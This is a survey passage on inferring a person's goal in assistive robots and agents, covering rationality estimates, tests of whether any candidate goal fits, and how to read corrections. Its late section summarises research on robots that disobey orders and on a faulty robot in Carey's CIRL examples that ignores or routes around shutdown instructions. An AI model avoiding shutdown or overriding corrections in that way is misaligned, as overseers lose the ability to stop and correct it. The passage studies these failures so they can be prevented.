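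Model confidence can also work without a list of goals. Nakamura and Bansal applied it to a neural network that predicts how other cars will move. They kept β between a chosen minimum and 1. They divided the variance of the network's predictions by β, so that low confidence widened the range of expected movements. In one of their driving scenarios, a human driver makes a U-turn that the network doesn't foresee, and the cars crash if the autonomous car doesn't estimate confidence. With confidence estimation, the autonomous car detects the possible collision two seconds earlier and stops before the stop line.

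### Faster joint inference

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) combines goals and β in the same way but predicts people's movements much faster. Its program draws thousands of pairs of a goal and a β from the joint belief, simulates a walk for each in parallel on a graphics processor, and counts how many simulated walkers end up in each place.

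With 8,192 walkers, five values of β and ten goals, a ten-step prediction took 0.008 seconds. Ordinary Python code on a central processor took 2.493 seconds, which gives the 300-fold speed-up that Lu and colleagues report. Compiled code on the same processor took 0.229 seconds, so the speed-up over this fairer baseline is about 29-fold.

They then tested the method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five people and 21 possible goals, the robot made about 11 predictions a second and averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people, eight goals and a different planner, it made 45 predictions a second and reached 1.1 metres per second.

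At first, the robot was too cautious in the trials because the predicted positions of several people filled most of the free space, so Lu and colleagues restricted the predicted movements of anyone standing still. They also reset the belief about a person's goal and β whenever that person left a goal. Some near misses still occurred, which they attribute to tracking errors and model mismatch, and people often changed course in response to the robot.

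The speed-up applies to predicting where people will go. Updating the belief about the goal and β already took little computation, since with five values of β and ten goals there are only 50 probabilities to revise after each observation. For an assistant with a short list of goals, the main delay is waiting for the person to act, which faster hardware cannot shorten. Lu and colleagues show that joint inference can run quickly around several people, but they report no trial in which a person's goal was missing from the list, so their results don't show that it can detect a missing goal.

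### Clumsy users and missing goals

The assistant cannot tell from a low β whether the person is clumsy or wants a goal that isn't on the list. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) uses the same score as Fisac and colleagues and also estimates β from a user's inputs, but interprets β as the user's expertise. Designers can therefore attribute the same low β to either the model or the user.

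Suppose another person wants A but steers badly, making four of ten moves towards A, three towards B and three towards C. With β fixed at 1, the assistant correctly assigns 96.5% probability to A. When it estimates β, it assigns 94% to β = 0 and only 53% to A. After seven moves by a capable person heading straight for C, the probabilities are almost the same, 95% for β = 0 and 53% for A, so the assistant's belief does not distinguish the two people.

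The empowerment fallback is a reasonable response to both problems, since it neither pushes the clumsy person towards a wrong goal nor blocks the capable person. But the clumsy person loses help that would have been right, and may need it more than most people. To do better, an assistant would have to know which problem it faced, because it should steady the clumsy person's movements towards A but add C to its list of possible goals for the capable person.

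The behaviour itself does contain a clue, because ten moves in the same direction don't look like random movement. At β = 0, the model expects a third of the moves to go towards C, but all of them do. This setting beats the other explanations only because they fit worse. People seem to use this kind of clue. In *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka found that when observers saw a movement on a direct path to a place they might not have thought of, they came up with a new goal to explain it. An assistant that can only explain the moves using goals A and B with different amounts of noise cannot do this.

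Systematic bias creates a similar difficulty. A joystick that always drifts left causes errors in one direction, whereas a low β predicts errors in every direction. The person who moves towards C each time might want C, or might want A and have a joystick that keeps pulling them off course. Both explanations can predict exactly the same moves, so the assistant cannot tell which is correct by watching more of them.

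The Boltzmann formula has a similar ambiguity because β and Q appear only as a product. Doubling every value and halving β leaves the probability of every action unchanged. If β could be negative, a person who wants to reach A would also be indistinguishable from one who wants to avoid A but tends to choose badly. The assistant therefore can't learn both what a person values and how well they pursue it from their actions alone. The designer has to add assumptions, such as a fixed scale for the values and a β that is never negative.

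A crude noise model can still be useful when people make systematic errors. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulations and a user study that, even then, fitting β to a person's behaviour improved estimates of what they wanted. A fitted β can stop a learner from drawing too strong a conclusion from each choice, though it doesn't explain the bias.

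Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it, and offer a mathematical explanation. If a person always makes the best choice, their true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β. If they make a poor choice, the probability the model gives it under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. A higher β also concentrates the posterior on fewer rewards. They therefore recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available. For an assistant with a fallback, a lower β means less confident help and more time spent on empowerment.

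### Calibrating β to each user

A designer can separate clumsiness from a missing goal more reliably by first watching the person pursue a known goal. Ghosal and colleagues gave people four known reward functions and asked for five responses according to each, such as demonstrating a good route or choosing between two routes. They picked the β that made these responses most probable. In simulated grid worlds, the fitted β clearly outperformed a default of 1 when the simulated people were very noisy, and did about as well as the true β.

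Jain calibrated β for people operating a robotic arm. Six had spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy, and 24 had no motor impairment. Half of each group steered with a joystick and half with a sip-and-puff device, which the user controls by breathing through a tube. Everyone first completed a training task with known goals. Jain then chose the β that gave the most accurate goal probabilities on that task, measured by log-loss, which penalises confident errors heavily.

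Using each person's own β gave significantly lower log-loss than using values fitted to other people. Joystick users had higher β values than sip-and-puff users, so β reflected the device as well as the person. An assistant that reused a β from one device on the other could mistake the change of device for a failure of its model.

The benefit for assistance was less consistent. Jain compared a method that used the calibrated β with one that used only the arm's distance from each goal. Participants without impairments finished significantly faster with the calibrated method on both devices. But for users with impairments who steered with a joystick and kept to one goal, the calibrated method did not infer the goal better than distance alone. Jain suggests the joystick may have produced noisier signals for these users. There were only three of them, so the comparison is weak evidence.

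*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) fits the rationality coefficient β to each person and lets it vary with their situation, which would suit someone who steers well in open space but badly near obstacles. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) calibrates its goal-inference model in advance on 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) treats β as a parameter of the user model and notes that such parameters can be learned from demonstrations where these exist.

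Calibration alone does not detect a missing goal, and it can bring back the original error. Jain's method and that of Ghosal and colleagues both keep the calibrated value fixed. If the assistant learns that the person heading for C has a β of 1 and fixes it there, it will again put 99.98% probability on A after ten moves. Jain's method assumes that both the user and the robot know the set of possible goals. The robot's share of control, which can reach 70%, grows with the gap in probability between the two most probable goals, so a confidently wrong posterior would give the robot its largest share.

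It would be better to use the calibrated value as a baseline and keep estimating β during the task. If someone who normally acts with a β of 1 suddenly appears to have a β near 0, a missing goal is a more plausible explanation than clumsiness, although fatigue or a faulty joystick could also cause the drop.

This comparison works least well for people whose normal β is low. Suppose the assistant takes A to be the goal, considers the person's normal β and a β of 0 equally likely at the start, and applies no smoothing. To become 95% sure that β has fallen to 0, it needs ten moves towards C if the normal β is 1, but 222 if the normal β is 0.2. The people who find it hardest to control a machine may therefore wait longest before the assistant notices that it has guessed the wrong goal.

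## Testing whether any candidate goal fits

Because the goal posterior measures only relative fit, the assistant needs a separate test of whether any candidate goal fits well enough to act on. A falling β is a sign that none does, but the assistant still needs a rule for deciding when β is too low. Bobu and colleagues propose one for a robot arm that learns from people how to carry a cup.

### A confidence value for every hypothesis

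The arm's hypotheses are not destinations. Each one is a set of weights on features of the movement, and the robot has to infer which features the person cares about. In the experiments there were three: how efficient the movement is, how close the cup stays to the table, and whether it stays clear of a laptop. The cost of a trajectory x is the weighted sum

C(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + θ₃Φ₃(x)

where each Φ measures one feature and each θ is its weight. Someone who cares only about the laptop has the weights (0, 0, 1). The Boltzmann model then applies to whole trajectories instead of single steps:

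P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β · C(x)) / Σ exp(−β · C(any trajectory))

Nobody can add up every possible trajectory, so Bobu and colleagues used a sample of 1,500. They considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, so the joint belief has 171 entries. Each demonstration updates every entry by Bayes' rule.

Since β multiplies the weights, β values can be compared across hypotheses only if the weight vector θ has the same length under each one. Bobu and colleagues therefore require θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² = 1.

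Their flag goes up when

the most probable β given θ is below ε, for every θ

The threshold ε depends on the task, and they suggest setting it with a few simulated trajectories. When the flag is raised, a robot working with someone could stop and ask for clarification. An assistant with an empowerment fallback could use the same flag to turn the fallback on.

In the room where the person wants C and the assistant knows only A and B, a single move towards C can raise the flag. If all values of β start out equally probable, that move makes the lowest value the most probable under both goals. But a person who wants A and acts with β = 1 also begins with a move towards C about a quarter of the time, so the flag can be a false alarm. The rule depends only on which β is most probable, not by how much, so an assistant that watches single steps should wait for several of them. A whole demonstrated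 trajectory carries much more information than one step.

### Twelve people guiding the arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a high shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The researchers varied the instructions to the participants. They ran the inference afterwards on the recordings, using the same three features each time.

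| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high β in 10 of 12 | Correct weights, lower β |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for all weights | Even more probability on the lowest β |
| The same, from a different position | No, but some routes also avoided the laptop | High β for "avoid the laptop" on some routes, low β for all weights on others | Low β, with "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead |
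| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several sets of weights favoured, no clear winner | Correct weights, fairly high β |

The first two cases support the method. In the first, two participants brought the cup too close to the laptop, which lowered the most probable β from about 100 for one very good demonstration to about 1 for all 12 together. The robot still found the right weights. In the second, people protected their own bodies, a concern the robot could not represent, and β was low for all the weights it considered. This case is the closest to a missing goal, and flagging low β would have caught it.

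The table case is the opposite failure. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point of the trajectory, so the best demonstration drops the cup to table height at once and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually because that seemed more natural, and the robot treated this as noise. An assistant could likewise abandon a correct candidate because the designer's formula for the goal differs from what people mean by it. Twelve demonstrations were enough to recover the right weights, but an assistant rarely gets twelve attempts at the same task. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing hypothesis from a poor model of how people choose.

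The researchers judged each case by the shape of the posterior rather than by setting a threshold and counting alarms. The studies are therefore good evidence that β tends to fall when a feature is missing, but they don't provide a detection rate.

### When the wrong goal fits well

The hardest case is the one in which people protected their bodies from a different position. Some took routes that also happened to keep the cup well clear of the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others took a short path without regard for the laptop, and β stayed low. All of them had the same instruction, so whether the robot detected its mistake depended on the route each person took.

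On the routes that avoided both, every signal available to the robot is wrong. The posterior favours one hypothesis, so an uncertainty-based switching rule would not trigger the fallback, and β is high, so the flag is not raised either. Changing the threshold would not help, because someone who cared about the laptop would have moved the arm in exactly the same way. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot may still do what the person wants through the other feature. That is true while the two aims call for the same movements, but the harm comes later, when the laptop is gone or the person sits somewhere else.

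Destinations can coincide in the same way. Suppose the person in the room wants a shelf just behind A. Their first ten moves go towards A, and goal A explains them about 1,000 times as well as random behaviour does. Then they walk past it. Each further step leads away from A and has a probability of only 0.09 under that goal, but if the comparison includes every move from the start, random behaviour becomes the better explanation only after six such steps. A comparison limited to the last three moves would favour random behaviour by about 51 to 1 after three steps. Discarding old evidence therefore makes detection much faster, but it cannot reveal the wrong guess before the person reaches A. By then, an assistant that was sure of A may have put something in front of the shelf.

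A longer list of goals makes such coincidences more likely. Bobu and colleagues concede that the only remedy is to gather more input, and more varied input, until no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it. In their hard case, the participants who ignored the laptop supplied that variety, but an assistant in the middle of a task usually has only one route from one person.

### Three tests from statistics

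Statistics offers several other ways to check whether a list of models is adequate. Three of them are easy to apply to the room, with β fixed at 1. (The figures below are arithmetic on the example.)

The simplest is a catch-all hypothesis. The designer adds "none of these" to the list of goals and gives it a prior probability π₀ and its own prediction of behaviour, P₀:

P(none | actions) = π₀ · P₀(actions) / [π₀ · P₀(actions) + Σ P(goal) · P(actions | goal, β)]

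Suppose the catch-all predicts random moves and starts at 10%, with the other 90% split evenly between A and B. After ten moves towards C, the catch-all has 83% of the probability. The probability of A peaks at 62% after two moves, so a rule that needs 95% confidence in a goal would never turn the fallback off. Allowing β = 0 has the same effect, because every goal then predicts random moves. Bobu and colleagues also use a catch-all for physical corrections, which treats a correction that no objective explains as noise.

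P₀ is hard to choose because it has to describe how people behave when they want something nobody listed. Random movement is a poor description of someone who walks straight to C. Under a better catch-all, the person would favour one direction, unknown in advance, and take it 80% of the time, with the other 20% split between the two remaining directions. This makes ten moves towards C about 46,000 times as probable as goal A does. It also helps distinguish that person from a clumsy one who wants A and makes four moves towards A, three towards B and three towards C. Goal A makes those clumsy moves 12 times as probable as the catch-all does.

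Unfortunately, it also explains ten straight moves towards A about twice as well as goal A does, so it would take probability away from the right answer. The designer could confine it to directions in which no listed goal lies, but that is close to adding C to the list. To make a catch-all better at predicting the behaviour of people with unlisted goals, the designer must already know more about those goals.

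A Bayes factor compares two explanations directly and needs no prior probability for "none of these":

Bayes factor = P(actions | random behaviour) / Σ P(goal) · P(actions | goal, β)

For ten moves towards C, the Bayes factor is 22 against goal A alone and 44 against the whole list, because half the prior probability is on B, which makes the moves very unlikely. The designer only has to choose how large a factor should trigger an alarm.

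But this test assumes that a person with an unlisted goal will look worse than random under every listed one. That is true for C but not for many other places in the room. Suppose the person wants D, which lies between A and C, and divides their moves evenly between those two directions. After 20 moves, goal A explains the behaviour 46 times as well as random movement does, and this ratio keeps growing with more moves. The most probable β under A is about 0.83, which is close to normal. This case is like that of the person whose route happened to avoid the laptop.

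A posterior predictive check drops the comparison with random behaviour. The assistant draws a goal from its posterior, simulates as many moves as the person has made, and calculates some summary T of the simulated moves. After many repetitions, it calculates how often the simulations were at least as extreme as the real behaviour:

p = Σ P(goal | actions) · P(T(simulated) ≥ T(observed) | goal, β)

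If T is the number of moves towards C, ten out of ten would occur in about one in 1.3 million simulations. For the person who wants D, ten or more out of 20 would occur in 1.2% of simulations. That is enough to raise some doubt about A, even when the Bayes factor only supports A.

| Check on goal A | Ten moves towards C | Twenty moves, half towards A and half towards C |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable β | 0 | 0.83 |
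| Random behaviour compared with goal A | 22 times better | 46 times worse |
| Chance of at least this many moves towards C | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.2% |

A predictive check needs no model of the unlisted goals, but which of them it can detect depends largely on the choice of T. A designer who had not thought of C might measure the total progress towards A instead. Ten moves towards C would still look unusual on that measure, since only about 1% of simulations make so little progress. The 20 moves towards D would look ordinary, since about a third of simulations make no more progress than that.

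The check is perhaps most useful after β has fallen, because the assistant can also apply it to the random explanation. Someone moving at random would take all ten steps in the same direction about once in 20,000 attempts. The clumsy person's split of four, three and three is as even as ten moves can be, so random movement explains it well. When β is low, failing the check on randomness therefore suggests a missing goal, while passing it suggests clumsiness. A joystick that drifts to one side would still look like a missing goal. Trying several summaries after every move also increases false alarms, so the thresholds would need to account for that.

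### Goal lists that change during the task

These tests can show that an assistant's list of goals is inadequate, but they don't supply the missing goal. A designer can't list every possible goal in advance either. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* works through every candidate goal and notes that this fails when there are too many goals and plans. Several recent systems instead generate candidates as they go. *MindZero* (2026) says that an assistant that has to come up with hypotheses from scratch must settle on a goal early enough to be useful, but can be heavily penalized if it settles on a wrong one.

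*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a changing list of candidate goals with a test of whether any of them fits. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model proposes goals that suit the scene, such as opening the oven. For each goal, the robot uses cosine similarity to compare the person's input with the movement it would make toward that goal. The similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If it is below 0 for every goal, the robot selects none and leaves the person in full control. The language model uses this failure when it next proposes goals.

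This is close to what the assistant in the room needs, but the test is lenient because a goal passes if the person's input is within 90 degrees of the robot's movement. A step towards C neither helps nor hurts someone who wants A, so its similarity to a step towards A would be about 0, which is the threshold. The robot also caps the probability of any goal at 95%. This should make it easier for another goal to overtake, but it doesn't prevent wrong help, because the robot starts to help at 80%. The robot's small share of the movement is a stronger protection. It is only 10%, so the person can always override it.

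To decide when the list is long enough, Fu and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimate:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (all proposals)

The program processes proposals until coverage reaches 95%. With 40 proposals, for example, it could stop if only two goals had come up just once. The remaining 5% is a poor prior probability for "none of these", because the formula estimates how likely the language model's next proposal is to repeat an earlier one, not how likely the list is to include what the person wants. If the language model never proposes C, coverage can reach 100% without it.

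Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks. When the robot already had suitable skills for a task, they succeeded more often and finished sooner with it than with two other assistance methods, and 11 of the 12 preferred it overall. Their success rates and completion times were similar to those for steering unaided, but they spent less time operating the controls. The study did not test the no-goal rule separately, so it is unclear how often the rule detected a missing goal or how much it contributed to these results.

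*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for conversational assistants in which a language model compares possible sets of goals in pairs. The more likely set gets two wins and the other gets two losses. If both are equally likely, each gets a win, and if both are equally unlikely, each gets a loss. The program keeps sets whose share of wins is high enough and not too variable, and it can talk further with the user about the rest. When all the sets are equally unlikely, all their scores fall, which cannot happen with posterior probabilities over a fixed list. But the scores only all fall if the sets are tied. If the language model rates A as unlikely and B as even less likely, A still gets two wins, much as Bayes' rule makes an assistant certain of A because B is worse.

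A program can also propose goals from the person's behaviour. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which observers guess the English word someone is spelling with a tower of lettered blocks. Their program proposes words that would complete what is already on the table, then evaluates each one against all the moves so far. When the player puts "i" on top of "nk", the program proposes "pink". When the player then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes much less likely and the program drops it.

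Evaluating each new candidate goal against earlier moves allows a late proposal to win. If a program proposed C only after ten moves, C would explain those moves about 118,000 times as well as A, and nearly all the probability would shift to C at once. This is more useful than an alarm, which wouldn't show the assistant how to help.

However, the coincidences that mislead tests of fit can also mislead proposals based on behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues included "garden path" scenarios, in which the first few moves suggest a plausible but wrong word. Human observers often held on to that word, as did the version of the program that tracked only two guesses. Versions that tracked more guesses tended to avoid this because they kept proposing new words at every step. Across all the scenarios, the blocks could spell 145 to 807 words, and the program gave the true word an average probability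 of only 15% to 18%. An assistant this unsure could not pursue a single goal with much confidence, but a switching rule based on uncertainty would at least keep it in its fallback mode.

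## Reading the person's corrections

The assistant detects a falling β or a failed test of fit by watching where the person goes. Once it starts to help, the person can also act against the help. Corrective input is any action by the person that opposes, undoes, overrides or stops what the assistant is doing, such as pushing back against a robot arm, returning a block to its old place, taking over the joystick, repeating an instruction or pressing a stop button.

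People object to software agents in much the same ways. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which uses recorded sessions to simulate users of coding agents, sorts pushback into four kinds: users say the agent got something wrong, refuse or revert its work, interrupt it, or change the approach because of what it did. In one session in *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and resent the request word for word.

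Taken alone, the second request adds almost nothing, because the agent already had the same words. As a response to the installation commands, it shows that the agent misunderstood them. An ordinary step is evidence about where the person wants to go, whereas a correction is mainly evidence about what the assistant has just done. A model of corrections therefore has to include the assistant's own action:

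P(correction | goal, assistant's last action)

Suppose a person pushes back at 5% of steps when the assistant has the right goal and at 60% when it has the wrong one. (These rates are invented for illustration.) Each push multiplies the odds that the goal is wrong by 12. If the assistant starts with a 10% chance that its goal is wrong, and treats pushes as independent, the chance rises to 57% after one push and 94% after two. The assistant can make this update without a candidate goal that explains the push. If it instead started with a posterior of 99.98% on its goal, it would need four pushes before the goal seemed more likely wrong than right.

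### Pushes counted as ordinary moves

Most goal inference methods have no such model of corrections and treat a push as one more move. In the room where the person wants C, with β fixed at 1, ten moves towards C have made the assistant 99.98% sure that the goal is A. It starts pulling the person towards A. The person resists, and because A and B lie in opposite directions, each push looks like a move towards B. The last column of the table comes from a second calculation in which β could be 0 or 1.

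| Pushes after ten moves towards C | Probability of B, β fixed at 1 | Probability that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 14% | 99.95% |
| 4 | 59% | 99.97% |
| 6 | 99.1% | 99.90% |

After four pushes, B replaces A as the assistant's most likely guess, with a probability of 59%, but B is also wrong. After two more, the assistant is nearly certain of B. A switching rule with a 95% threshold turns the empowerment fallback on at the third push but turns it off again at the sixth.

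The person does little better if they stop after the third push and head for C again. After two moves, the probability of A is back at 97%, the fallback turns off, and the assistant starts pulling towards A again. From then on, the person has to push the assistant away after every two or three moves.

The estimate of β is a much clearer signal. After four pushes, the probability that β = 0 is above 99.9%, because neither A nor B explains ten moves towards C followed by four in another direction. But the signal fades if the pushes continue, because goal B explains them well, and after 15 pushes β = 1 is again the more probable value. An assistant should therefore keep corrections separate from ordinary moves even when it estimates β.

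### Grading each push

Bobu and colleagues developed a method that decides how much a robot arm should learn from each push. The arm is carrying a cup along a planned trajectory, chosen with its current weights on features such as the cup's height above the table. When someone pushes it, the program does the following:

1. It estimates the trajectory the person wanted by bending the planned one in the direction of the push:

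   wanted trajectory = planned trajectory + μ · M⁻¹ · push

   Here μ sets how far the trajectory bends, and the matrix M spreads a push at one instant smoothly over the path around it.

2. It calculates how the wanted trajectory changes the features the robot knows about, and finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. It then estimates β from the effort the person wasted:

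   β = k / [2λ · (|push|² − |gentlest push|²)]

   Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ says how much people mind the effort.

3. It uses β to estimate the probability that some objective known to the robot explains the push. A variable E stands for the answer, with 1 for explained and 0 for unexplained. The program knows which values of β to expect in each case from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers had assigned.

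4. It updates the weights and plans a new trajectory:

   new weights = old weights − α · w · (wanted features − planned features)

The step size is α, and w runs from 0 to 1. The value of w grows with the probability that E = 1 and also depends on how well each value of E predicts the change in features.

At w = 1 this is the usual update, which takes every push at face value. At w = 0 the push changes nothing.

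Suppose the robot models only height, and only the downward part of a push changes it. A push 10 degrees from straight down wastes little effort. An equally strong push 80 degrees from straight down lowers the cup only slightly and wastes nearly all of its effort, so its β is about 32 times lower. The person making the second push was probably trying to correct something other than height.

Under the formula, pushing twice as hard at the same angle counts as four times as much wasted effort, so β drops to a quarter. A person who shoves the arm because it is badly wrong can therefore look less intelligible than one who nudges it.

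Bobu and colleagues first tested β on recorded pushes. They asked 12 people to push the arm once during a run along a fixed path, to change the cup's height, angle or distance from their body. The researchers then recalculated β with different sets of features, so that the same push was explained under one set and unexplained under another. β was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

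Average β differs clearly between explained and unexplained pushes, but β is less reliable for judging a single push. It stayed near zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, because some people pushed more efficiently than others. A clumsy push can therefore have a low β even when it concerns a feature in the robot's model. In the recordings, unexplained pushes also changed the values of features in the model, so a robot that learned from every push would learn things people didn't mean to teach it.

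The researchers then ran a user study in which the arm learned while people corrected it. Twelve participants saw the trajectory they were to teach and pushed the arm towards it. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Each participant used both the weighted update and the usual one, without knowing how either worked.

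The main measure was regret, the gap in features between the trajectory people were teaching and the one the robot followed. When the robot lacked the feature, the weighted update had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small disadvantage to the weighted update in that case, but there was no sign of a large one.

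Participants also reported less unintended learning with the weighted update (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. One would expect this from a method that only reduces false learning. When someone tilts a cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, the robot can avoid drawing false conclusions about height, but it still can't learn to keep the cup upright.

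### Discarding or heeding

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying out a task close to a person could ignore a correction that no hypothesis explains and carry on as planned. An assistant with an empowerment fallback could instead treat the correction as a sign that its guess about the person's goal may be wrong. The choice between these responses largely determines whether corrections can help an assistant recover from a confidently wrong posterior.

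It can be reasonable to discard a correction. People bump into robots, and an arm that abandoned its task at every bump would be of little use. The robot's plan may also be mostly right. In the user study, the robot was taking the cup to the correct place, and people objected to one aspect of how it did so. Carrying on with the plan led to lower regret than learning something false from the correction.

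When the assistant has the wrong goal, however, continuing to pursue it causes harm. If C is missing from the hypothesis space, the assistant can't explain corrections in favour of C, so a rule that discards unexplained corrections removes the ones the assistant most needs. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that modify themselves. If such an agent prunes a concept like consent from its hypothesis space, it treats human corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper presents this as a theoretical category of failure and does not claim to have shown it in deployed systems.

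An assistant can reconcile the two positions by separating what it believes from what it does. An unexplained push is poor evidence for A or B, so w should be close to zero and the goal posterior should stay put. The same push is good evidence that the assistant should stop acting on that posterior. Using the fallback makes sense when

P(goal is wrong) > c / (c + L)

where c is the cost of falling back needlessly and L is the cost of continuing with wrong help.

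In the centre layout of Du and colleagues' grid, the fallback took about two more steps than correct goal inference, while a blocked goal used up nearly all of the 1,000 steps. The assistant should therefore fall back there once the chance that its guess is wrong exceeds about 0.2%, so almost any objection should be enough. In the Overcooked kitchen, where their empowerment method did worse than random actions, a needless fallback would do far more harm, and the assistant should wait for stronger evidence. Discarding a correction seems right when it concerns style and wrong when the assistant's help could block someone. If the assistant can't tell which kind of correction it has received, it should decide by how much harm a mistake would do.

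The user study tested only the first half of this arrangement. The robot reduced its learning from unexplained pushes, but it never switched to a different kind of help. Bobu and colleagues mention switching to a richer hypothesis space as future work.

### Obedience under a wrong model

When an assistant treats a correction as a warning that it may have misread the person's goal, it gives the person's objection priority over its own inference. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should defer in this way. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot can obey or do what it thinks the person would prefer.

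"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that if the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences does better on average than one that always obeys, though it must sometimes disobey to do so. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should defer to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

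The result depends on the robot's model being correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

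They also propose a way for the robot to notice missing features:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period.
2. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under them.
3. If the answer is yes nearly every time, it starts acting on its own inference. Otherwise, it keeps obeying.

The second step can fail because some orders make no sense under any preferences the robot can represent. Suppose the robot scores actions by a weighted sum of features, and one action lies exactly halfway between two others on every feature. No set of weights makes the middle action the single best one. A person who orders it has either made a mistake or cares about something the robot doesn't measure.

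With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. It is an early example of what an uncertain designer would want, because the robot switches to a safer way of helping when the test of fit fails. However, it then simply obeys orders, which requires a person who can give complete ones.

The test can also fail to detect a missing feature, for a geometric reason. If ten actions are scored at random on nine or more features, each action will be the best under some weights. The simulated task had ten actions and ten features, so the test could not detect the loss of a single feature. With more features, almost every order can be explained, so the advice to include too many weakens the test.

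Carey (2017) raises a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game.) Earlier theorems showed that a robot uncertain about the person's preferences has a reason to accept correction, because the correction is informative. Carey points out that this argument fails when the robot's reward function contains an error the robot does not consider possible.

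In his example, the robot has the wrong reward function 10% of the time, and half of those cases lead to a loss of 50. The average loss is therefore 2.5, while the person can gain at most 2. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects a good outcome from continuing and ignores it. If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to obey the instruction, the person can gain 0.9 on average.

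Even the hard-coded rule doesn't stop the robot from avoiding the shutdown instruction. In another version of the game, the robot can take a route on which the instruction is unavailable, and the faulty robot takes it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the designer instead sets the reward so that the robot is indifferent to being shut down, a tiny benefit from the route without the instruction is enough to make it avoid shutdown.

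Carey also describes a case in which the test proposed by Milli and colleagues fails. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the person chooses the good one throughout the trial period. The robot predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never obeys a shutdown order. The assistant in the room makes a similar error when it records resistance to A as movement towards B, although in that case β at least shows that something is wrong.

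These games are hand-built, so they show that the guarantees can fail but not how often. But a missing goal is the kind of error Carey describes, and he argues for a practical remedy. He proposes a small module that watches for shutdown commands, can override everything else, and is simple enough for engineers to verify. An assistive arm could have a similar module that turns on the fallback when it detects a sustained force against the arm's motion, regardless of the goal posterior. The module would depend on a force sensor and a threshold, which are easier to check than a list of goals.

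Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead treat the correction as part of goal inference. In their block-building example, a strong prior could lock the robot into the wrong structure. They prevent this by having the robot assume that the person chooses each block partly for its effect on the robot. Someone who wants the true shape would place a block at the side, while someone who wants the other shape would do slightly better to place it on top. A block at the side therefore signals the true shape, and as the person's assumed rationality increases, the robot's belief in that shape approaches 100% from any starting point.

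This makes the robot far more responsive to the person, but both shapes have to be on its list. In the room, an assistant that knew only A and B would probably take the first push away from A as a deliberate request for B, making in one step the mistake that the ordinary assistant made in four. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out actions that are very unlikely under every goal, and say that a robot that saw one would typically lose situational confidence and choose not to act. An assistant that reads corrections as signals therefore still needs a separate test of whether any goal fits.

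### People who do not push back

All of these methods work only if the person objects in a way the assistant can recognise. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, found that people often adapt to the assistant instead. In their study, 24 people played a computer game in which a fast-moving ball pops bubbles. The players steered without help, shared control equally with an assistant, or let the assistant do all the steering and use their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted.

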